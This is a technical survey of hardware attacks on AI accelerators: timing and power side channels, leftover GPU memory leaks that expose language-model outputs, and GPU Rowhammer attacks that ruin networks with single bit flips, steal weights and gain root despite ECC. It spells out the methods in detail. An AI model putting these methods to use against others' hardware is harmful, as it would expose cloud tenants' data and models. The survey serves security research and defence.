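*Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) describes an experiment in Amazon's cloud on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange. A sensor that the researchers built in one part of the chip picked up voltage changes caused by a neural network in another part, although the two had no direct connection. Amazon gave each FPGA to only one customer at a time, so the experiment only imitated an attack by one tenant on another.

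Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, found a leak that attackers can exploit without power readings. Each core in Intel's recent Xeon server CPUs has a matrix multiplication unit called AMX. When the unit is idle, the core turns it off in stages to save energy, a technique called power gating. One multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is fully on and about 20,000 if it is in the deepest stage of shutdown. An attacker who shares the core can time their own multiplication. If it is fast, another program has used the unit recently.

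The timing is useful to an attacker when a network decides as it runs how much work to do. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, the researchers tested an image-recognition network that stops early when it is confident. In 20,000 trials, the attacker could tell whether it had stopped early 99.72% of the time. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training. The researchers used this to guess whether an input had been in the training data of a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and were right 81% of the time.

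They also tested a model that sends each input to one of two sub-networks, called experts. The attacker always identified the right expert when one had at least eight more layers than the other. Accuracy fell to 69% with a difference of three layers, and with a difference of two the attacker did no better than guessing. The attack probably would not work on Mixtral, the open model that the test imitated, because its experts are all the same size.

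The Xeon is already a data-centre chip, so the attack does not need to be scaled up from a small board. However, the attacker must run on the same core as the victim, which a cloud company can prevent by giving each customer whole cores. The timing difference can be detected over a network, but a channel built that way carried only one bit every 15 seconds. Kalyanapu and colleagues suspect that power gating in GPUs and other accelerators leaks similarly, but they did not test any.

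Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that blocks the most serious versions of the attack on its servers. Keeping the unit constantly awake also removes the signal but increases power use by up to 12%. Keeping it in its deepest sleep state uses no extra power but makes programs up to 35% slower.

### Leftover data on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested GPUs from seven vendors, and those from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm leaked the leftover data described earlier. This data came from local memory, which threads in the same block share. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT gaming card, a program could read about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran. The victim's language model had 33 layers and reused the memory for each one, so a single query exposed about 181 megabytes.

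That is too little to steal the model's weights, but the victim was using a public model, which the attacker could recognise from the fragments and download. The input to the last layer took up only 4 kilobytes, so it fitted in local memory. With this input and the public weights, the attacker could calculate the model's answer word by word. Some words were missing, repeated or replaced by similar ones, but the answer was readable. To simplify the demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf had replaced one routine in the victim's software, so an attack on the original version would take more work.

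Clearing local memory fixes the leak only if no other program can run first. One driver for AMD chips already cleared it in a separate job, but an attacker's program could run just before that job. Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, though an M2 laptop was still vulnerable in January 2024. Qualcomm released a patch for some devices.

AMD created a mode that clears the data and prevents more than one program from running on the GPU at once. It can slow the GPU, and an administrator has to turn it on. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists four of its Instinct data-centre accelerators, the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X, among the products that need the fix. Eviden (2025), a server maker, confirmed that the flaw affects the MI250 and MI300A in its machines. For virtual machines that share an MI210, the fix is dated June 2025, about 17 months after the flaw became public.

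This leak therefore extends to large AI chips, at least when customers share one. Sorensen and Khlaaf think big cloud companies rarely share GPUs in a way that would allow the leak, but could not confirm this.

AMD has since disclosed related flaws. Its *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes data left in the GPU's main memory, which newer Linux drivers clear. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* offers the same optional mode for a leak from registers, which hold the values threads are working on. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-0427* describes a flaw in the MI210 that lets an administrator of one virtual machine access GPU registers belonging to another. These notices confirm that the flaws exist but give little detail about what an attacker could recover.

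### Which chips outsiders have tested

Published research covers some accelerators well and others hardly at all.

| Chip | Can a university buy it? | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | Yes | Many, including leaks between programs |
| NVIDIA Jetson | Yes | Some weights, from electromagnetic emissions |
| Google Edge TPU | Yes | Network structure, from electromagnetic emissions |
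| Intel Xeon with AMX | Yes | Network decisions and training data, from timing |
| AMD Radeon, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs | Yes, in ordinary devices | Leftover data |
| AMD Instinct | Yes, in servers | No university attack found; AMD confirms leftover data |
| Google cloud TPU | Generally not; Google rents it out | None found |
| Amazon Trainium | No; Amazon rents it out | None found |
| Huawei Ascend | Mainly in China | None found |

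An empty row means the chip lacks testing, so it isn't evidence that the chip is safe. Results from related products are weak evidence about these chips. The Edge TPU shares a name with Google's cloud TPUs but is a tiny chip for running small models, and Amazon's FPGAs have little in common with Trainium. *NVBleed* suggests that the links between other companies' accelerators may leak as NVLink does, but it tested only NVIDIA's.

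A university that rents a cloud TPU or a Trainium chip can look for leaks between its own programs, but it cannot open the server and attach a probe.

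## Rowhammer: flipping bits in GPU memory

Unlike the attacks described so far, which let one program learn about another, Rowhammer lets a program change data it has no permission to write. The program does this by flipping bits in rows of memory near its own. Kim and colleagues described the effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014. In 2025, a University of Toronto group published the first attack on a graphics card's own memory, and the same group later wrote *GPUBreach*.

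Accidental bit flips, such as those caused by stray particles, occur in unpredictable places and rarely recur in the same cell. Rowhammer tends to flip the same weak cells each time, so an attacker can find those cells first and then arrange for a victim's data to be stored in them. Rowhammer also differs from a software bug that lets a program bypass its permissions, because attackers only have to read their own memory, which the page table allows. A patch can correct such a bug, but Rowhammer's cause is in the memory chips, so software updates can only make the attack harder.

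### The race against refresh

The attacker repeatedly opens one row of memory, called the aggressor, to flip bits in another row, called the victim. Each opening drains only a little charge from the victim's cells, so it takes thousands of openings to make the chip misread one. Some cells store a 1 as a full charge and others store it as no charge, so bits can flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

The threshold is the smallest number of openings that flips a bit. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite thresholds of about 139,000 for DDR3 (an older type of computer memory), 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, which phones use. The threshold has fallen as manufacturers have packed smaller cells closer together.

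An attacker has to flip a bit before the victim row is next refreshed. The memory controller sends a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds or so, and each command restores only some of the rows, so a full cycle takes 16,384 commands and up to 32 milliseconds. A bank needs about 45 nanoseconds between row openings, so at most about 700,000 openings fit into a 32-millisecond cycle. That would be plenty to reach a threshold of 10,000 if nothing else protected the victim row.

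Manufacturers therefore added a defence called target row refresh. The memory chip tracks rows that are opened unusually often. When a refresh command arrives, the chip may also refresh the neighbours of those rows, which restores their charge before any bits flip. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can open many decoy rows to make it lose track of the real aggressor row. Manufacturers do not publish how the defence works.

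### How GPUHammer reached the memory

A 2018 Rowhammer attack called Grand Pwning Unit ran on the GPU inside a phone's processor, but it attacked the CPU's memory. A graphics card's own memory looked much harder to attack. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) had to deal with an undocumented memory layout, slow access, fast refresh and an unknown defence.

Reading a row that is already in the bank's buffer does not reopen it, so the attacker has to alternate between rows in the same bank, which requires knowing which addresses share one. NVIDIA does not disclose this layout, and its software hides physical addresses even from privileged users. The researchers inferred the layout from timing. Two addresses in different rows of one bank take longer to read together, because the bank has to close one row before opening the other.

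The first measurements were too noisy because the card's memory chips sit at different distances from the processor. A single read took anywhere from 280 to 370 nanoseconds, which overlapped with the 360 to 380 nanoseconds for pairs of reads that competed for a bank. The researchers then compared only addresses with similar single-read times, which separated the two groups cleanly. Mapping a bank took about four hours, but they could reuse the map because the driver arranged very large blocks of memory the same way after every restart.

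Reading GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, at least four times as long as reading a CPU's memory. A single thread that waits for each read to finish can open rows only about 100,000 times in 32 milliseconds. Divided among 20 rows, that is 5,000 each, too few to flip bits. But GPUs are designed to hide such delays by running many threads. The researchers spread the reads across several warps, so new requests reached the memory while earlier results were still returning. This raised the total to about 620,000, close to the theoretical limit.

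Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, which refreshes its memory faster than the standard requires. They measured 1,407 nanoseconds between refresh commands, which gives a full refresh cycle of 23 milliseconds, compared with 32 to 64 milliseconds for CPU memory.

To get past the unknown defence, the researchers combined decoy rows with short pauses that kept the attack synchronised with the refresh commands. Attacks on CPU memory had shown that a defence is more likely to miss the same aggressor repeatedly if the timing stays constant. One weak cell flipped consistently with patterns of 17 or more rows but never with fewer, so the chip can probably track 16 rows per bank.

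The attack succeeded by a fairly small margin. The largest pattern opened 24 rows once per interval, or 16,384 times each per cycle, and the most sensitive cell needed about 12,300 openings to flip. If the chip could track 32 rows, the attacker would have to open at least 33. Spreading the same total number of openings across them would give each row fewer than 12,000. Doubling the number of tracked rows might therefore have stopped this version of the attack. It might not have stopped *GPUThor*, in which Lin and colleagues opened the aggressors more often than the decoys.

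### Eight flips

The researchers turned ECC off and hammered four banks of the A6000 for about 30 hours each. They found eight flips, with at least one in each of the four. Six changed a 0 to a 1, and two changed a 1 to a 0.

The four banks hold about 4.3 billion bits, so cells that this attack could flip were extremely rare. Searching all 384 banks on the card one at a time at the same speed would have taken about 16 months.

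One card is a small sample. Lin and colleagues explain that testers can swap CPU memory modules, but GPU memory is soldered in place, so each new sample requires another expensive card. Later tests indicate that the first card was not unusual. Hu and colleagues, mostly at the University of North Carolina, tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. A third group's attack, GeForge, produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

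### How one bit can ruin a model

Even eight flips were enough to do serious damage, because some bits matter far more than others. Many AI models store each weight as a 16-bit number. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent E, and ten give a fraction F. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

For 0.5, the sign and fraction are 0 and the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary, since 2^(14 − 15) is 0.5. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 01110 into 11110, which is 30, so the number becomes 2^(30 − 15), or 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction would change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

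Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so the top bit of their exponent is 0. Flipping it to 1 typically makes the weight 65,536 times larger. Each layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, so one enormous product can outweigh all the others and give the following layers a wrong result to work with.

Lin and colleagues tested this on five image-recognition networks. The attacker and victim took turns on the same A6000. The attacker first found a weak cell in their own memory, then released the block containing it while keeping the nearby rows. RAPIDS, a popular memory manager, reuses released memory immediately, so it gave the block to the victim, who stored the network's weights there. The attacker then hammered those rows. A turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, which is enough for about ten refresh cycles.

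One of the networks, ResNet50, normally identified 80% of images correctly. After a single bit flip, it identified about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other four networks did equally badly.

The attacker could influence which weight the flip hit, but not which bit within it. The researchers tried four of the weak cells. Flips in two of them hit the top bit of the exponent and ruined every network. Flips in the other two hit bits of the fraction and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

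The published figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each moving the victim's data by a random distance. With one of the harmful cells, eight attempts were enough to cut accuracy by more than 99% on average, so reporting the worst results does not exaggerate the danger much. The attack did little damage to networks with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips lined up with the top bit of the exponent. The researchers expect a longer search to find one that does.

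This sabotage is easy to notice, so a network that is wrong 99.9% of the time would probably not stay in service for long. Other researchers have used bit flips to plant backdoors, which make a network misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor would be harder to detect, but GPUHammer did not attempt one.

The attack also depends on how the operator has set up the GPU. All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC can repair, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on. Later attacks got past ECC, as the next section explains. The attacker and victim must also have data in the same bank. Lin and colleagues point out that MIG prevents this by giving tenants separate memory channels, and that confidential computing prevents it by assigning whole GPUs to one customer, but they did not test either.

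Software could make the attack slower. If the driver placed memory differently each time, the attacker would have to map the banks again for every run, though the GPU might translate addresses less efficiently. A memory manager could also wait before reusing released blocks, but this would leave some memory idle. A more fundamental solution is to count how often every row opens, so that decoys no longer help the attacker. The DDR5 standard for computer memory includes a way to do this, but using it on GPUs would require new memory chips.

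### Cards on which nothing flipped

The Toronto group found no flips on most types of card it tested. GPUHammer failed on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU and on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory. Lin and colleagues tried a much stronger attack on other cards in *GPUThor*, also without success.

| Memory | Where researchers tested it | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Yes |
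| GDDR6 | A10 and RTX 3080 laptop GPU | None |
| GDDR6 | Newer Ada-generation cards, including the L4 and L40 | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM2 | Laboratory boards | Yes, in all six chips |
| HBM2e | A100 | None |

In the later tests, the researchers hammered only 1 gigabyte of memory on each card that showed no flips. Even the original, weaker attack caused flips on the A6000 at a rate of 16 per gigabyte. If the other cards had been equally vulnerable to these patterns, testing a gigabyte would almost certainly have revealed flips.

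The choice of patterns is a more serious limitation. On the A6000, GPUHammer's patterns of 8, 12 and 16 rows caused no bit flips in any of the four banks, although the card is now known to be highly vulnerable. The stronger attack was developed against the defence in one group of GDDR6 cards, so its failure on another card may mean that the memory resists Rowhammer, or only that the card's defence works differently.

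The difference more likely comes from the memory chips, or how NVIDIA configures them, than from the processor. The A10 uses the same processor design as the A5000 and A6000, and the RTX 3080 laptop GPU uses the same one as the A4000. The Toronto group's own A6000 has Samsung memory, but the researchers could not see who made the memory in the cloud machines. If the manufacturer matters, a card's model name may not be enough to tell whether it is vulnerable.

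HBM is the most important case for data-centre AI chips. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues tested six HBM2 chips at ETH Zürich, using FPGA boards to send commands directly to the memory instead of going through a GPU's memory controller. Bits flipped in every row they tested. The most sensitive row had a bit flip after they opened each of its two neighbours 14,531 times, which took 1.3 milliseconds. In the row with the most flips, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped.

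Leaving a row open for longer also made bits easier to flip. With the shortest permitted opening time, flipping a bit took an average of about 84,000 openings of each neighbouring row, compared with 376 at the longest time the standard allows, 35.1 microseconds.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers had turned off ECC and, for most of the experiments, refresh, which also disabled the chips' defences. But they also examined the hidden defence in one chip. They let a row lose charge until it was close to losing data, opened the row next to it, and sent a refresh command. If the data survived longer than it should have, the defence must have refreshed the row.

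They repeated this test and found that the defence could act on every 17th refresh command. It picked out the first row opened after it last acted, and any row that received at least half of the openings between two refresh commands. Adding four or more decoys bypassed it. They then caused bit flips with refresh running at its normal rate, though apparently still without ECC.

So HBM2 cells can flip, and at least one HBM2 chip's built-in defence can fail. The A30 also uses HBM2, yet the Toronto group's attack caused no visible flips there. The A30's memory may be less sensitive or have a better defence, or the attack may not have opened rows in the right pattern. On an A100, flips may also go unseen because, according to Lin and colleagues, its memory chips have built-in ECC, which can repair a single flip before any program reads the data. A tester who finds no flips on a GPU cannot easily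 tell which explanation is correct.

ECC inside the memory might not stop a stronger attack. In one chip the Zürich group tested, about 975,000 of 18 million 64-bit words had more than two flips, too many for common ECC schemes to detect reliably. That test ran without refresh, so it does not show that an attacker could cause as many flips on a working GPU.

The newest data-centre chips use HBM3 or HBM3e, which neither group tested. Their behaviour is hard to predict from the HBM2 results because the newer memory has different cells and additional defences. Repeating the Zürich experiments on HBM3 chips would be the most informative test. In 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote that no open-source test equipment existed for HBM2e, HBM3 or GDDR6.

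## From flipped bits to control of the machine, with error correction off and on

GPUHammer could ruin a neural network, but it gave the attacker no new rights on the machine. Four attacks published in 2026 achieved privilege escalation, meaning a program gained powers the system had never granted it, such as access to other users' memory. Root is the most powerful account on a Linux machine. A program with root access can read any file, change any setting and turn off most security software.

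Three separate groups presented GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach in the same session of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. All three attacks worked on cards with ECC off. GPUThor followed at another conference in November. It flips far more bits and gained root access on a card with ECC on.

### Why page tables are the best target

A flip in ordinary data changes one value, and the attacker needs another weak cell in the right place to change anything else. But a flip in a page table can redirect the attacker's program to different memory.

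Flipping bit k of the address in a page-table entry changes that address by 2^k bytes. Suppose an entry points to the attacker's own data, 10 gigabytes from the start of memory, and bit 30 flips from 0 to 1. Since 2^30 bytes is a gigabyte, the entry now points to the page at 11 gigabytes. If another user's data is there, the attacker can read that one page. If one of the attacker's own page tables is there, the attacker's program can write page-table entries as if they were ordinary data and point them at any page on the card, without flipping another bit.

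The hard part is getting page tables into the right places. The driver normally keeps them away from user data, so an attacker has to fill the driver's reserved area until it places new tables among ordinary pages. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found that the driver reserves space for page tables 2 megabytes at a time. An entry takes 16 bytes and usually covers a 2-megabyte page, so one region holds 131,072 entries, enough for 256 gigabytes of data, while the A6000 has only 48 gigabytes of memory. The researchers instead made the driver use 4-kilobyte pages, whose entries take 8 bytes each, so that filling a region took only 1 gigabyte of data.

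They also needed to know when the driver had created a new region. When GPU memory is almost full, a new region pushes some data out to the host, and a program can measure the delay. This is a timing side channel like those described earlier, but it reveals the driver's use of memory.

Hu and colleagues calculated that a flip in GDDRHammer has a 4.7% chance of being useful for this purpose, which is the product of two probabilities. The first is 12.5%, because only 16 of the 128 bits in an entry move the address somewhere useful. The second comes from the driver, which never puts page tables and user data in the same 2-megabyte block, so a block boundary has to fall between the rows the attacker hammers and the row that flips. Neighbouring rows are about 768 kilobytes apart, so the chance of this is 37.5%.

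In practice, 9.2% of the flips were usable, because the hammered rows were often further from the victim than the calculation assumed. At that rate, fewer than one of GPUHammer's eight flips would have been usable on average. An attacker may have to cause dozens of flips to get the one usable flip the attack requires.

### Three attacks with error correction off

GDDRHammer is by Hu and colleagues at the University of North Carolina, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Georgia Tech. They hammered the rows on both sides of the victim row, while GPUHammer had hammered only one. They had to find these rows by trial, because rows with consecutive addresses are not always next to each other on the chip. Hammering from both sides lowered the number of row openings needed to flip the weakest cells from about 13,000 to 8,500. They also timed their reads for the part of each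 refresh interval that the memory's defence did not sample.

On one A6000, they found 379 flips in four banks. GPUHammer's software found 11 on the same card. (The abstract gives an average of 129 flips per bank, but this comparison works out at 95.)

They then tested 16 more A6000s. Of the 17 cards, 16 had bit flips, at rates from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, so one card can be about 17 times as vulnerable as another of the same model.

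None of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, the newer model in the study, had any flips. Accounts of the study can be confusing on this point because the two models have similar names. The RTX A6000 belongs to the Ampere generation and the RTX 6000 Ada to its successor, but the paper sometimes calls the newer card "Ada RTX A6000". The summary on *GPU Memory Exploits*, the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' project website, mentions both generations without adding that only the older one had flips.

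Hu and colleagues suggest that the Ada cards were safe because their GDDR6X memory has better defences. But in *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues classify Ada workstation cards as GDDR6, and they found no flips on them either. If that classification is right, the protection comes from something in newer GDDR6 chips or in how NVIDIA configures them.

Once attackers can edit page-table entries, they can also change the field that specifies whether a page is in GPU or CPU memory, and so make the GPU read and write CPU memory. Over 100 trials, GDDRHammer took an average of 63 seconds to flip a bit and reach CPU memory, not counting the earlier search for a usable flip. The demonstration was also simplified, since the victim program printed the address of the secret the attacker was looking for.

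*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacks the page table one level higher. The team came from Clemson, Purdue, Rochester, the University of Western Australia and the company HydroX AI. An entry at this level normally points to another table. After the flip, it points to a page of ordinary data where the attacker has written a fake table. The GPU then uses the fake table as if the driver had written it. The researchers used this to open a root shell, a command line with root privileges. They found most of their flips on the RTX 3060.

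GeForge also weakens the defence, mentioned earlier, of placing memory differently on each run. An attacker's map of the memory banks can go out of date when the driver, operating system or CPU changes. Wan and colleagues avoided remapping the banks by recognising pages during the attack from how their addresses compete for space in the L2 cache. Random placement would therefore delay such an attacker less.

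GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only if the IOMMU is off. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* states that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which wrongly implies that disabling it makes the attack on the host harder. The condition is easy to meet because, according to Lin and colleagues, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, commonly leaves the IOMMU off by default.

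GPUBreach is the only one of the three attacks that works with the IOMMU on, as Schneier on Security noted. Lin and colleagues corrupted the driver's data in the part of host memory that the GPU can still access. The driver used this data without checking it properly and wrote to operating system memory it should not have touched, which gave the attacker a root shell. Gururaj Saileshwar, of the Toronto group, attributed this step to "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver" in The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (2026).

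NVIDIA can fix such bugs with a software update, and GPUBreach would then need new bugs to reach the host. But the attacker would still control the GPU's memory. On a card that programs take turns using, the Toronto group used that control to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography, which resists attack by quantum computers, and to read the weights of a language model. By changing one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, they also cut the accuracy of image-recognition networks from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights did not change, so an owner who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

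### Why GPUThor flips so many more bits

GPUThor differs from the earlier attacks mainly in how often it opens the aggressor row. Lin and colleagues compiled the flip rates each team found on an A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker gained | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined neural networks | Not relevant |
| GeForge | 18 | Root access | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root access, through driver bugs | On |
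| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all CPU memory | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Access to all GPU memory in about a minute | On |

An attack needs decoy rows to divert the memory's defence from the aggressor row, but opening each decoy takes time that could be spent opening the aggressor. GPUHammer opened 24 rows equally often, so the aggressor received only one twenty-fourth of the openings. Attacks on CPU memory do much better by opening the aggressor more often than the decoys.

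Requesting the same row from a GPU's memory again does not reopen it, because the memory controller merges repeated requests. Lin and colleagues detected this from timing. Reading nine different rows took 484 nanoseconds. When repeat reads of the aggressor replaced one or two of the decoys, the round took 469 nanoseconds, which suggests that the memory had opened fewer rows. When the researchers spread the repeats across different warps and different parts of the row, the time returned to about 484 nanoseconds, so each repeat had probably opened the row again.

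Merging probably also explains why GeForge did little better than GPUHammer on the A6000. Wan and colleagues designed their pattern to send extra requests to the aggressor row, but most of those requests seem to have been merged before they reached the memory.

Avoiding the merging helped only a little at first. On an A5000, opening the aggressor row twice as often in each refresh interval raised the average from 21 flips per bank to 32.5. Opening it four times as often cut the average to 16.3, because too few decoy rows were left to hide the aggressor.

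The larger gain came from working out when the defence acts. Earlier studies had assumed that it could act at every refresh command. Lin and colleagues took a reproducible flip and stretched the attack pattern over more and more refresh intervals. The flip recurred with patterns of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 intervals, all of which divide evenly into 72. Patterns longer than 36 intervals almost never worked. The defence therefore probably acts about once every 72 intervals, or about ten thousand times a second on the A6000.

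An attacker who knows this can spread the decoys over several intervals and use more of the openings on the aggressor row. GPUThor opens that row about 110,000 times in each refresh cycle, almost seven times as often as GPUHammer. GPUHammer could flip only the most sensitive cells, while GPUThor can also flip cells that need several times as many openings.

Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same A6000, where GPUHammer's pattern produced 22 flips and GPUThor's produced 57,247, about 2,600 times as many. On the A5000, where GPUHammer's pattern produced 658 flips, the increase was 143-fold. The figures of 114,488 and 16 flips per gigabyte differ by a factor of about 7,000, but they aren't directly comparable because they come from separate studies.

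The A5000 was the most vulnerable of the four cards, with about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 550,000 for the best attack on DDR4 computer memory. With so many flips, an attacker soon finds a usable one. When the Toronto group combined GPUThor with GPUBreach's software, the time to take over the A6000's memory, including the search for a usable flip, fell from almost 22 hours to just over a minute.

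### How error correction works and fails

ECC stores check bits alongside the data, each calculated from a different group of bits. A small version, called an extended Hamming code, protects four data bits with four check bits. The data goes in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits go in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. Three of the check bits each make the number of 1s in one group even:

- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
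- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The check bit in position 8 makes the number of 1s in all eight positions even. For the data 1011, the memory stores 01100110.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 5 flips | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
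| Positions 5 and 6 flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positions 5, 6 and 8 flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the mistaken repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the bit at position 5 flips, groups 1 and 4 each have an odd number of 1s, while group 2 still has an even number. Adding the labels of the two odd groups gives the position of the flip, 1 + 4 = 5. The total number of 1s is also odd, as expected after a single flip, so the memory controller flips the bit at position 5 back.

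If positions 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 are odd, which points to position 3. But the total is even, so this cannot be a single flip. The controller can detect the error but not repair it, because flips in positions 1 and 2, or 4 and 7, would give the same result.

If position 8 flips as well, the total becomes odd again, and the check results match those for a single flip in position 3. The controller then flips position 3, which was correct, leaving the data as 0101 instead of 1011. The new word passes every check, so the program gets no warning that its data is wrong, which engineers call silent data corruption.

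NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code that its GDDR6 cards use. Lin and colleagues infer from their experiments that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. Every uncorrectable error they found had at least two flips within 32 bytes, so the code protects blocks no larger than that. The card sometimes corrected two simultaneous flips within 32 bytes, which suggests that each 32-byte block has two halves with separate check bits.

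The inferred scheme has one byte of check bits for every 128 data bits, which is too few to correct every single flip and also detect every pair of flips. Correcting any single flip in n data bits takes r check bits, where 2^r is at least n + r + 1, because the check bits need a different value for a flip in each of the n + r positions and one more for no flip. For 128 data bits, r must be at least 8, and detecting every pair of flips takes a ninth check bit. The card may store extra check bits somewhere else, or its code may miss some pairs of flips.

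### The attack with error correction on

GPUThor produces so many flips that some land close together. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases across the four cards of two bits flipping within the same 16 bytes, and two cases of three bits flipping. The A5000 had 306 of the pairs and both triples. But the researchers could not turn ECC on for the rented A5000, so they tested ECC only on their own A6000.

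The researchers hammered four of the card's memory banks and found 94 errors that the card could detect but not repair, and one silent corruption. In the silent corruption, three bits had flipped and the card's error correction then flipped a fourth bit that had been correct, as in the small example.

Even a detected error can do harm, because on these cards it stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. The A6000 had about one such error an hour during the hammering. Lin and colleagues cite an average repair time of 0.3 hours for cloud GPUs, so an attacker who kept hammering would put the card out of service about 23% of the time.

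Each of these errors also makes the card replace the affected row with a spare. A bank has eight spares, and after the ninth error the card reports a fault that entitles the owner to a replacement card. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use the attack to get free replacements.

The silent corruption changed the address in a page-table entry without interrupting the program. Lin and colleagues could then continue as in GPUBreach, gaining root access and taking over the host while the IOMMU was on.

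An attacker can exploit some errors even after the card detects them, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs and still uses the corrupted page-table entry in that time. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places where an attacker could exploit them. Ten milliseconds was too short for GPUBreach's route through the driver, but with the IOMMU off, the researchers gave their program root access in less than one millisecond. They assumed that the attacker had already learned, through a side channel, where the host stores the program's access rights.

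The demonstration was limited to one A6000, with one generation of memory and no other users, and the route that works with the IOMMU on relied on a single silent error. The researchers also had privileged access while they looked for errors. They read the errors' locations in the system log and changed the card's stored settings so that it would not retire damaged rows. They describe a slower search that avoids triggering detected errors. That search took about four days, and the final attack then took less than two minutes.

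Those four days of searching are a bigger obstacle in a cloud than on a workstation. Weak cells differ from card to card, so attackers have to search the card they plan to attack. A user of a shared workstation can spend days searching one card, but a cloud customer may get a different card each time they rent one.

### Defences

ECC is still worth turning on, although it does not make the card safe. On the A6000, it lengthened the attack from about a minute to about four days, which may give someone time to notice it, and left the attacker very few usable errors.

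Turning on the IOMMU also helps, because it blocks the direct route from the GPU to the host that GDDRHammer and GeForge used, and driver updates can close the indirect route that GPUBreach used. Neither measure protects other users' data on the GPU itself, but the driver could do so by keeping page tables physically separate from user data. Hu and colleagues warn that the driver would have to account for the real layout of the rows, because some flips occurred 15 rows away from the aggressor by address.

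#### Stronger codes

A stronger code, such as Chipkill, could repair or detect more flips. IBM designed Chipkill for servers so that memory could survive the failure of a whole chip. The extra check bits in a stronger code would take up more memory and bandwidth, and the existing code already reduces the bandwidth of an A6000 by up to 12%, according to Hu and colleagues.

On the A5000, pairs of flips were about 150 times as common as triples, so a code that also caught every triple would probably stop almost all of the silent errors that GPUThor can cause today. But this rough estimate rests on only two triples, and a more intense attack would produce larger clusters. Researchers have already defeated the error correction inside DDR5 computer memory.

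Some newer data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. This prevents one tenant from crashing the others' programs, but it does not help with silent errors, because the card never detects them.

#### Counting row openings

The more fundamental solution mentioned earlier, counting how often each row opens, should also stop GPUThor. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the memory chip signals the controller to pause so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. The attacker could then no longer exploit the long gaps between the defence's actions.

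However, a feature in a memory standard may go unused. DDR5, like GDDR6, includes refresh management, but Hu and colleagues cite tests in which no CPU used it. Lin and colleagues add that nobody has measured the overhead of most of the proposed hardware defences on GPUs, where speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

#### Monitoring errors

Administrators of existing cards can watch the counters that record repaired errors and retired rows. These may reveal an attack, because attackers must search for a long time to find usable errors. With ECC off, GPUThor's best pattern flipped about 1,500 bits an hour on the A6000, and ECC would repair and count most of those. A healthy card should repair very few errors, so a sudden rise would be noticeable.

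The card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. Silent errors, the most dangerous flips, do not make the card retire a row, so an administrator who watches only for retired rows would miss them.

Attackers can use the same information. Any program can read the count of repaired errors, but each reading takes about 178 milliseconds. The Toronto group used a faster signal to find weak cells with ECC on: the time the card takes to report each repair to the driver. A test program that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 milliseconds when the card repaired an error. Hiding the counter would therefore not keep this information from attackers. Monitoring also depends on an honest administrator, since whoever controls the machine can ignore the warnings or turn ECC off.

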